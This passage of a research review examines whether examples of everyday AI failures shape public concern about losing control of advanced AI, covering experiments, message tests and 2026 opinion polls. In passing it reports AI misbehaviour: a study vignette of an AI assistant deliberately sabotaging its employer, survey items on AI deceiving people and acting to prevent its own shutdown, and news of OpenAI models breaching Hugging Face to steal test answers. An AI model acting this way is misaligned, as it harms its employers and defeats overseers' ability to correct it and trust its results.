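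His arithmetic is correct, but he assumes that hearing a request and solving a scientific problem depend on the same ability. The assistant may have misheard him over a running tap, and such a mistake is very weak evidence of what another AI system can do with a typed question.

It is unclear whether many people would go that far. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research by Vafa and colleagues in which people used an AI's performance in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature. So a misheard timer might not change what people think AI can do in science. However, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this.

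Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. When people's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. All three tasks involved the same AI, and people's judgment of a kitchen speaker might carry over less to a different company's most advanced model.

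The newest experiment found less evidence that mistakes on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

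Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's conclusions may depend on how clearly they can see a tool's pattern of errors. Their participants saw ten attempts in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to learn. A campaign text usually describes one crash, so its readers have no pattern to learn from and may rely more on what the same mistake would mean if a person made it. The easy errors did also lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more, on questions such as whether it makes them more productive.

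If Dreyfuss and Raux are right, self-driving cars and voice assistants are poor examples for conveying how powerful AI could become. Most adults can drive and understand a spoken request, so people will take a failure at either as a sign of low ability. A car that drives well won't impress them nearly as much as an AI that does something most people can't.

### When an AI does harm on purpose

A person may distrust a colleague because he seems careless or because he seems dishonest. Experiments that use benefit calculations and mathematics problems test something like distrust over carelessness, while *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested distrust over dishonesty.

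In the main experiment, 684 Americans read about an office assistant called Ezal, described to some as a human and to others as an AI. In one version, Ezal deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted the whole department. In the other, Ezal downloaded ordinary software and followed the rules. Participants then rated how likely AIs and humans in general were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

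When Ezal was an AI, the sabotage raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was human, the rating for humans in general barely changed (4.05 and 4.15). The "double standard" in the title refers to this difference in how much the ratings changed. Even after reading about the sabotage, people expected less immorality from AIs than from humans.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 720 people, found no such double standard. It asked about chatbot assistants and human assistants instead of all AIs and all humans. An assistant's sabotage damaged its group's reputation to a similar degree whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. Manoli and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with the findings on benefit algorithms. They suggest that people see human assistants as fairly alike but humanity as varied, which would fit the outgroup explanation.

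The sabotage is closer to loss of control than a car crash is, because the assistant was competent enough to carry out a plan against its employer's interests. One item in the immorality scale also comes close to describing resistance to correction. Participants rated how likely AIs were to do something illegal even if an authority figure told them not to. The published score averages this item with others about behaviour such as cheating and betrayal, but the data are public, so another researcher could analyse this item separately.

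No version of the story had the assistant cause the same disruption by accident. The experiment therefore can't show whether a reliability failure, such as a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian, would also make people expect AI to behave badly.

### Attitudes after self-driving crashes

Surveys before and after real crashes have mostly asked about self-driving cars alone. Korosec (2018) reported in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* that the share of US drivers too afraid to ride in one fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December, according to surveys by the motoring organisation AAA. After the Tempe crash in March 2018, the figure rose to 73%, according to The Truth About Cars' *In Wake of Crashes, Public Confidence in Self-driving Cars Pulls a U-Turn* (2018). This was still slightly lower than in early 2017. The crash probably contributed to the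 rise, but a fatal Tesla crash was also in the news that spring.

An earlier crash, involving a Tesla, had less effect on opinion. Fortune (2016) reported on surveys taken after news of the crash broke. Awareness of self-driving technology had risen by about 10 percentage points in six weeks, but the Boston Consulting Group found no significant change in public opinion over the year. The crash may have drawn attention to the technology more than it turned people against it.

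*Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* cites earlier research in which news of an accident reduced trust in self-driving cars mainly among people with a positive attitude toward them. These people then stopped tweeting about the cars' benefits.

None of these results shows whether a crash changed attitudes to chatbots, medical software or advanced AI. Finding out would require a survey that asked about AI regularly, to compare answers from just before and just after a crash. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes such a survey, which began asking Americans every week in 2020 how much they supported developing AI and later began asking daily. It started too late for the Tempe crash, but it could show whether a later crash lowered support for AI. It would not show whether the people who changed their minds feared faulty products or loss of control.

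### Why distrust can lower concern about loss of control

The same failure can make people both distrust all AI and think it less powerful. These two beliefs were almost the same in the benefits studies, where distrusting an algorithm meant expecting it to make errors. The sabotage experiment measured distrust of how AI behaves, which people can feel even if they think AI is very capable.

People worry about loss of control only if they believe both that an AI could become powerful enough to escape human control and that it might then act against their interests. Multiplying the probabilities they assign to these two judgements gives a rough estimate of how likely they think the danger is. In the table, the same person reads either about a wrong timer or about deliberate sabotage.

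| Invented figures | Before | After the wrong timer | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes powerful enough to escape control | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Such an AI would act against people's interests | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Both | 10% | 7.5% | 15% |

The wrong timer makes this person slightly more suspicious of how AI would behave, but she thinks loss of control is less likely because she now considers AI less powerful. Her suspicion would have to rise from 20% to about 33% to offset that. For a reliability failure, the effect on estimates of AI's power therefore probably matters more than the effect on trust. A survey that measured only her trust in AI would not detect that she now thinks loss of control is less likely, and researchers could count the example as a success for the campaigner.

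She might also conclude that such an unreliable system should not run a hospital or a power grid. That worry is sensible, but it is about reliability rather than loss of control.

These calculations assume that people judge future AI by today's products, which none of the experiments tested. The people FrameWorks interviewed in 2020 expected AI to keep improving, and some thought it would eventually surpass them. Someone who expects this could laugh at a smart speaker that confuses fifteen with fifty and still worry about future AI systems.

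## Experiments that compare present harms with warnings of extinction

Debates about whether one AI risk crowds out another usually concern the *distraction hypothesis*, which holds that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. The worry about device examples is the opposite, that talk about today's AI draws attention away from advanced AI. Researchers have tested the distraction hypothesis in large framing experiments, which also collected data on the opposite effect. Others have asked people to choose between messages about the two kinds of risk.

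### The case for distraction, and a reply

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The next month, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

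The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American* the same year. They were still criticising talk of extinction in May 2026. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, they described a panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders on the existential threat of AI as part of his "descent into doomerism" (Bender and Hanna, 2026).

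The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). His title is a slogan for the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

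Seven people died on *Challenger*, and a disaster with advanced AI could kill eight billion. Price suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Without claiming that extinction is likely, he argues that critics would need to be extraordinarily sure before dismissing it, and that *Nature*'s editors lacked the expertise to be that sure.

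Price answers the charge of distraction by arguing that people can care about both kinds of risk. He adds that regulators have to deal with both, and that decisions made now may limit later choices. He accepts that time and money are limited. But his argument is about how scientists and institutions should weigh risks, so it isn't evidence of how readers actually divide their attention.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has since said he was wrong to believe the distraction argument. In a passage quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, he separates a version about what individuals think from one about the coalitions that lobby for laws. He thinks events have supported neither version, but survey experiments can test only the first.

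### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments on whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 and involved 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

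Each experiment randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about catastrophic risks from AI, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

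Participants then rated statements about AI's *capability* to cause various outcomes, the *likelihood* of each outcome within ten years, and the size of its *impact* if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would probably look true by chance, so they also adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

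| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
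| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. The third experiment gives the best evidence because it was the largest. Its estimates and unadjusted p-values imply that concern is unlikely to have fallen by more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point scales for present harms, so a large distraction effect would have been visible.

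The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated present harms as 0.42 points less serious. After adjustment, the difference was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. It may be a contrast effect, with job losses and misinformation seeming less serious when compared with the end of humanity. But the same people rated present harms as, if anything, more likely, and the fall did not recur in the third experiment.

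The second and third experiments also differed in design. Half the participants in the second were British, and each person rated only one statement about each kind of outcome, while people in the third rated all the statements. Either difference, or chance, could have affected the result.

The LessWrong essay overstates the evidence when it concludes that extinction headlines clearly increased concern about present harms. Only the first experiment found a rise that remained significant after adjustment. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

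In every group of the third experiment, including the one that had just read about extinction, people rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they took the catastrophe literally. The ten-point scale may partly explain this, since someone who gives widespread job losses a 9 can rate the death of everyone only one point higher. Price's rule depends on extinction being vastly worse than other harms, so it would have little force for a reader who thought them equally bad.

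### What the headlines leave open about device examples

For device examples, it is more useful to compare people who read about present harms with people who read nothing. If the first group rated catastrophe as less likely, that would be evidence that stories about present harms draw concern away from advanced AI, while a higher rating would be evidence that they increase that concern.

Hoes and Gilardi include a graph of how each group in the third experiment rated catastrophe, but their text does not estimate how much the present-harm headlines changed those ratings. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate this. With about 1,200 people in each group, the third experiment could reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.11 standard deviations, which is smaller than any of the experiments on everyday uses of AI could detect.

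A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that the effect of extinction warnings on concern about present harms is a poor guide to the effect of present harms on concern about extinction. Most participants already thought present harms likely, so a few headlines about extinction would not make them forget fraud or job losses. Their belief in catastrophe was weaker, so stories about present harms might displace it more easily. A story about deepfakes could confirm a reader's impression that AI risk means deepfakes, or it could make her wonder what else AI might do.

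Ratings also measure distraction imperfectly, because a person can give biased hiring software and loss of control the same rating and still think only of the software when she writes to her representative.

Rankings would reveal more, because moving one problem up a list moves another down. Participants in the first two experiments ranked outcomes by impact, and those in the second also ranked them by likelihood. The article's text does not report whether the headlines changed these rankings.

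Even a clear result from these data would apply to present harms in general. The headlines were about AI's effects on society, and a story about biased decisions or misinformation may affect readers differently from one about a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian.

### Choosing between messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues required 1,063 Americans to choose among 18 short messages, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

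Their method is a *best-worst choice*, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times on average, and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times.

The simplest way to score a message is to take the share of times people chose it as best and subtract the share of times they chose it as worst. If people chose at random, each share would be 25% and the score would be zero. A message chosen as best 40% of the time and as worst 15% of the time would score 25 points. Because people have to choose, they can't call everything very important, as they often do on rating scales.

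Messages about jobs did best. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

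Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could drag down its average. This happened with the mental health theme, where a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality did badly. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero. Three different messages about extinction might also have produced a different score.

More importantly, the scores only compare the 18 messages with each other, so a high or low score doesn't show whether a message would persuade people. The test had no group that saw no message, so it can't show whether the extinction messages raised concern, lowered it or had no effect.

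People may also believe a warning but still choose another message as more compelling. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. For a campaigner seeking petition signatures, what people consider pressing may matter more than what they believe, but their beliefs matter more for judging whether device examples distort their understanding.

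The test also didn't include a theme about faulty products. The results suggest that messages about familiar concerns can motivate people more than messages about extinction, but a job is familiar in a different sense from a kitchen speaker. Because everyone saw a mix of messages from several themes, the results can't show whether reading about jobs changed how people reacted to messages about extinction.

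The paper's conclusion supports campaigning on everyday concerns, a strategy some of its writers promote. Two of the four writers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. However, they take catastrophic risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

### Why extinction messages might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer two main explanations besides people's lack of personal experience to relate the danger to. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview. They may play down, avoid or reject the message. On this account, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but then makes them stop listening.

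The results of the message test don't fit this explanation very well. Weapons of mass destruction also kill many people, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. In focus groups about children, participants kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. These deaths seem to have made people more willing to engage. Perhaps people avoid thinking about their own death more than someone else's, but the test did not separate the two.

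The other explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's capability score doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4. Someone who sees the latest gain of 2 points and expects the same gain every year will predict a score of 20 after another eight years, when the actual score would be 1,024. A person who thinks this way will find it hard to believe that today's chatbots could lead to a superintelligence in her lifetime, so a warning about one will sound like fantasy.

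This could explain why people doubt that advanced AI will arrive soon, but the message test did not measure people's expectations of AI's progress or their anxiety about death. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring both explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that either applies to AI.

A simpler possibility is that people have other priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons people gave for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement. In the organisation's earlier research, 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems were more important. Climate change came up especially often.

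Climate change is a large, gradual and frightening danger, so these people evidently did not avoid all such subjects. Their answers aren't conclusive, because someone who is avoiding thoughts of death may not know it and may give a more respectable reason. But if priorities are the obstacle, gentler wording about death won't remove it.

Trippenbach and colleagues also compared Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, then stayed very low. In August 2025, after news of Adam Raine's death, searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

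Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little that month. The paper treats this rise as a by-product of the interest in AI suicides, so it may be a case of interest in a present harm spreading to advanced AI. The evidence is weak, because search totals don't show whether the same people searched for both topics or whether other news prompted the searches. The paper also describes search data as only a limited guide to what the public cares about.

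### When people get more than a headline

Experiments with short messages may understate the effect of a full argument. In a May 2024 survey experiment, about 3,000 American adults read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about AI's benefits, one of similar length about its risks, or, in the control group, only a definition of AI. The article about risks included surveillance, job losses and students who never learn to write.

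Afterwards, participants rated AI's future effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on a seven-point scale. The article about benefits raised their average rating by 0.40 points, and the article about risks lowered it by 0.80. The article about risks also increased support for federal regulation (by 0.21 points) and agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI (by 0.31 points). It made participants less confident that science in general solves more problems than it creates.

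In the experiment with pictures of Alexa and Siri, by contrast, a one-sentence warning had barely changed attitudes. The article's length and detail are a likely reason for the difference, although the questions differed too. The newer experiment also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not be applied to the control group. This may have left more attentive readers in the other two groups, so the comparison with the control group is not perfectly random.

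The article described present and near-term harms in several areas of life, and reading it affected trust in science as well as views of AI. This makes it more plausible that learning about present harms also affects views of advanced AI, but the survey had no questions about extinction or loss of control. Because the article combined many harms, nobody can tell which of them changed people's minds.

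A longer argument about extinction risk can also change opinions, at least among people who choose to hear it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions at the end.

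Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. In each survey, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

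The change was largest among newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' increase.

The study had no comparison group, and people who go to a talk with that title on a weekday evening are not typical of the public. Even before the talk began, 93% of the 89 participants agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have given higher estimates afterwards because they felt the event called for them. One of the two researchers was also the speaker whose persuasiveness the study measured.

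Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that people can't engage with extinction because it reminds them of death. This audience could ask questions and hear answers during an hour of discussion, which people reading a single sentence in a survey cannot do. The study did not vary whether the speaker used familiar examples, so it can't show whether they would have helped.

### Message tests from 2026

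Public opinion has changed since the headline experiments. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals who are concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A warning tested in 2024 might have a different effect on liberals today because more of them are already concerned.

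In early 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) tested how the script of a political advertisement affected people's votes. The script said that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that no credible research supports this figure, and that the firm measured how far the claim moved voters towards Democratic candidates. But people can change their vote because they fear for their jobs without forming any view about loss of control.

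A later test comes closer to how campaigners use present-day examples. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The plan was to build credibility by starting with present harms, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and then to introduce catastrophic risks, followed by regulation.

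In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Discussing present harms first was evidently not enough to make conservatives take the larger danger seriously, which is evidence that concern about present harms does not automatically spill over into concern about catastrophe.

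For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the Hugging Face breach. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI's models were trying to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Most participants had not heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

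If hearing about present harms had fixed people's attention on jobs and children, the story should have made less difference. These listeners had just heard about both and could still take in a warning about something else. This is mild evidence that present harms don't draw attention away from the larger risk when a campaigner goes on to explain it, although nobody asked the listeners which AI problem worried them most.

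The improvement may have had other causes. Engagious also replaced an unpopular argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising. In the new script, the firm admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that such films can make the risk seem less serious, but in these groups they may have helped people to picture it. The firm does not say how many people took part, and no group heard the Hugging Face story without also hearing about present harms.

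Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who measured only support for regulation would have concluded that the first script succeeded with conservatives.

The Hugging Face story apparently persuaded the people who heard it, even though it was new to most of them and is not a device example. This suggests that an example may not need to be familiar if it resembles the danger it illustrates. To test that, another group would need to hear about a car crash at the same point in the script.

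## Polls on concern about advanced AI up to late 2026

Polls show how opinion moves when millions of people hear the same news. By autumn 2026, that news included warnings from the heads of AI companies and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach. Polls can show when concern rose and what people had been hearing about beforehand, but they can't measure the effect of an example from everyday technology because no pollster randomly varied what people heard.

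### Widespread worry, low priority

In 2025, about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and Trippenbach and colleagues say that this share had held steady. But respondents to a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The survey covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

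In the same survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, similar to the share worried about loss of control. People therefore gave low priority to AI's everyday effects as well as to its distant dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people see AI as one of a wider set of pressures that make life less stable. If so, someone who fears that AI will take their job may tell a pollster that their main concern is unemployment.

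In the first half of 2026, far more voters were still concerned about AI than considered it a top issue. Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters in March and found 66% extremely or very concerned about AI, the same share as for Iran getting a nuclear bomb. Jain found in a poll from late May and early June that AI was a top issue for only 6% of voters.

Few polls test whether people understand the danger they are rating, but a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) did. It found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and the phrase "without proper safeguards" makes it easier to agree. The survey's knowledge test is more informative. Just under half of respondents correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer correctly judged its ability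 to act to prevent its own shutdown. Comparing AI to a car crash leaves out this resistance to shutdown, which is part of the argument about loss of control.

### Searches after the chatbot deaths

The rise in searches for "AI regulation" in late August 2025, after news of suicides linked to chatbots, stands out because of how little had happened before. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, such searches had stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and an international summit at Bletchley Park. (Google reports searches relative to the busiest period, so "near zero" means few compared with the peak.)

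These searches are the best evidence from public behaviour that harm from a familiar product can draw attention to AI policy. They are weaker evidence that this attention extends to advanced AI, because many people may have been looking for rules on children's chatbots. The product also differed from the usual device examples, such as a car that hits a pedestrian. The car is plainly failing at its task, whereas a chatbot that draws a teenager into a harmful relationship may be doing what keeps him talking.

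### The polls of autumn 2026

Five national polls appeared between mid-September and early October 2026. *Politico* commissioned one from the London firm Public First, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives its results. Reuters ran another with Ipsos and reported it in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The other three came from CBS News (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll and AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre. Ortutay and Sanders reported the AP-NORC results.

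| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for *Politico* | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most Americans worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
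| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Polls that asked about the end of humanity produced very different figures. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned, and Public First found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk, including 37% who called it significant or almost certain. In Jain's poll a few months earlier, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Opinion may have changed over the summer, but wording could explain most of the gap. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could be concerned about it, call the risk moderate, and still say that extinction is unlikely. That person would count towards the 73% and the 63% but not the 27%.

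Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Of the respondents, 52% chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. This question comes closer than a rating to showing which problem people have in mind, and the result suggests that about a third worry more about something like loss of control than about misuse. But the pollster supplied both answers, so people who worried most about faulty cars or lost jobs still had to pick one, unless they declined to answer or volunteered that AI would do no harm.

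People can also want protection from a danger that isn't their main worry. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the AP report, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce.

### What people had been hearing

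Quinnipiac's release opens by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Reuters gives more detail, starting with the Hugging Face breach, which neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew about at first. In September, a researcher left Anthropic, the maker of Claude, because he feared that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it.

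In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. In the Public First poll, about half thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity meant it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products.

None of these accounts mentions a self-driving car crash or a voice assistant's mistake. Such stories may still have contributed to concern, since journalists choose which events to mention alongside a poll. The events they chose involved insiders' fears for the future and agents skilled enough to break into a company. If that news did raise concern, it did so without focusing on an everyday device.

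### How much concern had really risen

Showing a rise in concern requires earlier answers to the same question. Quinnipiac's 73% has no obvious earlier figure to compare with, because the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, which surveyed 1,397 adults, reported how concerned people were about AI in general (80%) but nothing about human survival. Other questions have been asked before. The table draws on the March 2026 poll, on Quinnipiac University (2026) for its figures from the year before, on Pew Research Center (2026) and on Reuters.

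| Answer | Earlier years | First half of 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March | 53% in September |
| AI will mean fewer jobs (Quinnipiac) | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March | – |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 | 52% in June | – |
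| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | – | – | 36% in August, 39% in September |

These figures provide little evidence of a sudden jump in the autumn. The largest rises came before March 2026, which was before the breach. The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the pollster first asked the question in March, but the three-point rise from August to September could easily be due to chance if the two samples were about the same size.

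The earlier rise in Quinnipiac's polls also came partly from people forming an opinion. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm than good grew by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by four and the share with no opinion fell by seven.

Expectations of job losses rose in several polls. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup (2026) found 79% expecting fewer jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Up to mid-2026, the evidence of growing worry is firmer for jobs than for loss of control.

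YouGov has the longest polling record on extinction specifically. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024 the figure had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. YouGov (2025) found that concern rose again between March and June 2025. This rise came before the news of the chatbot deaths and about a year before OpenAI's agents got loose.

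The share of people who think AI is moving too fast had also been high for months. It was 63% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026). AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%, but it isn't directly comparable with Pew's because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said too quickly, which suggests the share had fallen by October, though the difference in wording makes this uncertain.

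The overall share of people concerned about AI can stay steady while Democrats and Republicans move in opposite directions. Around the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about half of Republicans. The gap grew from five points to roughly 25, which is probably too much to come only from differences between the pollsters. President Trump had pushed back against a slowdown between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him.

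### Why the sequence does not prove a cause

If concern rose after a warning, the warning may have worked, or concern may have been rising anyway, as the YouGov and Quinnipiac figures suggest it was. The researcher's resignation, Amodei's essay and the endorsements also came within about two weeks, so a poll taken afterwards can't separate their effects from one another or from that of the breach.

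Comparing the 69% who followed the news with everyone else wouldn't solve the problem, because people already worried about AI are more likely to read about it and would probably have been more concerned even if Amodei had written nothing. Pollsters also respond to the news. When they first ask about human survival just after a public alarm, they measure concern at a high point and have no earlier result to compare it with.

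YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity has risen since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same events, so either they heard different accounts of them or their reactions depended on something else, such as whether they trusted the politicians who dismissed the danger.

The warnings could still plausibly have affected the public, because experiments have shown that headlines about extinction can make people think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe. A daily survey with answers from just before and just after Amodei's essay would test this better than these polls do.

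### Comfort with devices and worry about AI

In 2024, the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults, asked the same people about a device and about AI. It asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. It also asked how worried they were that machines and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years.

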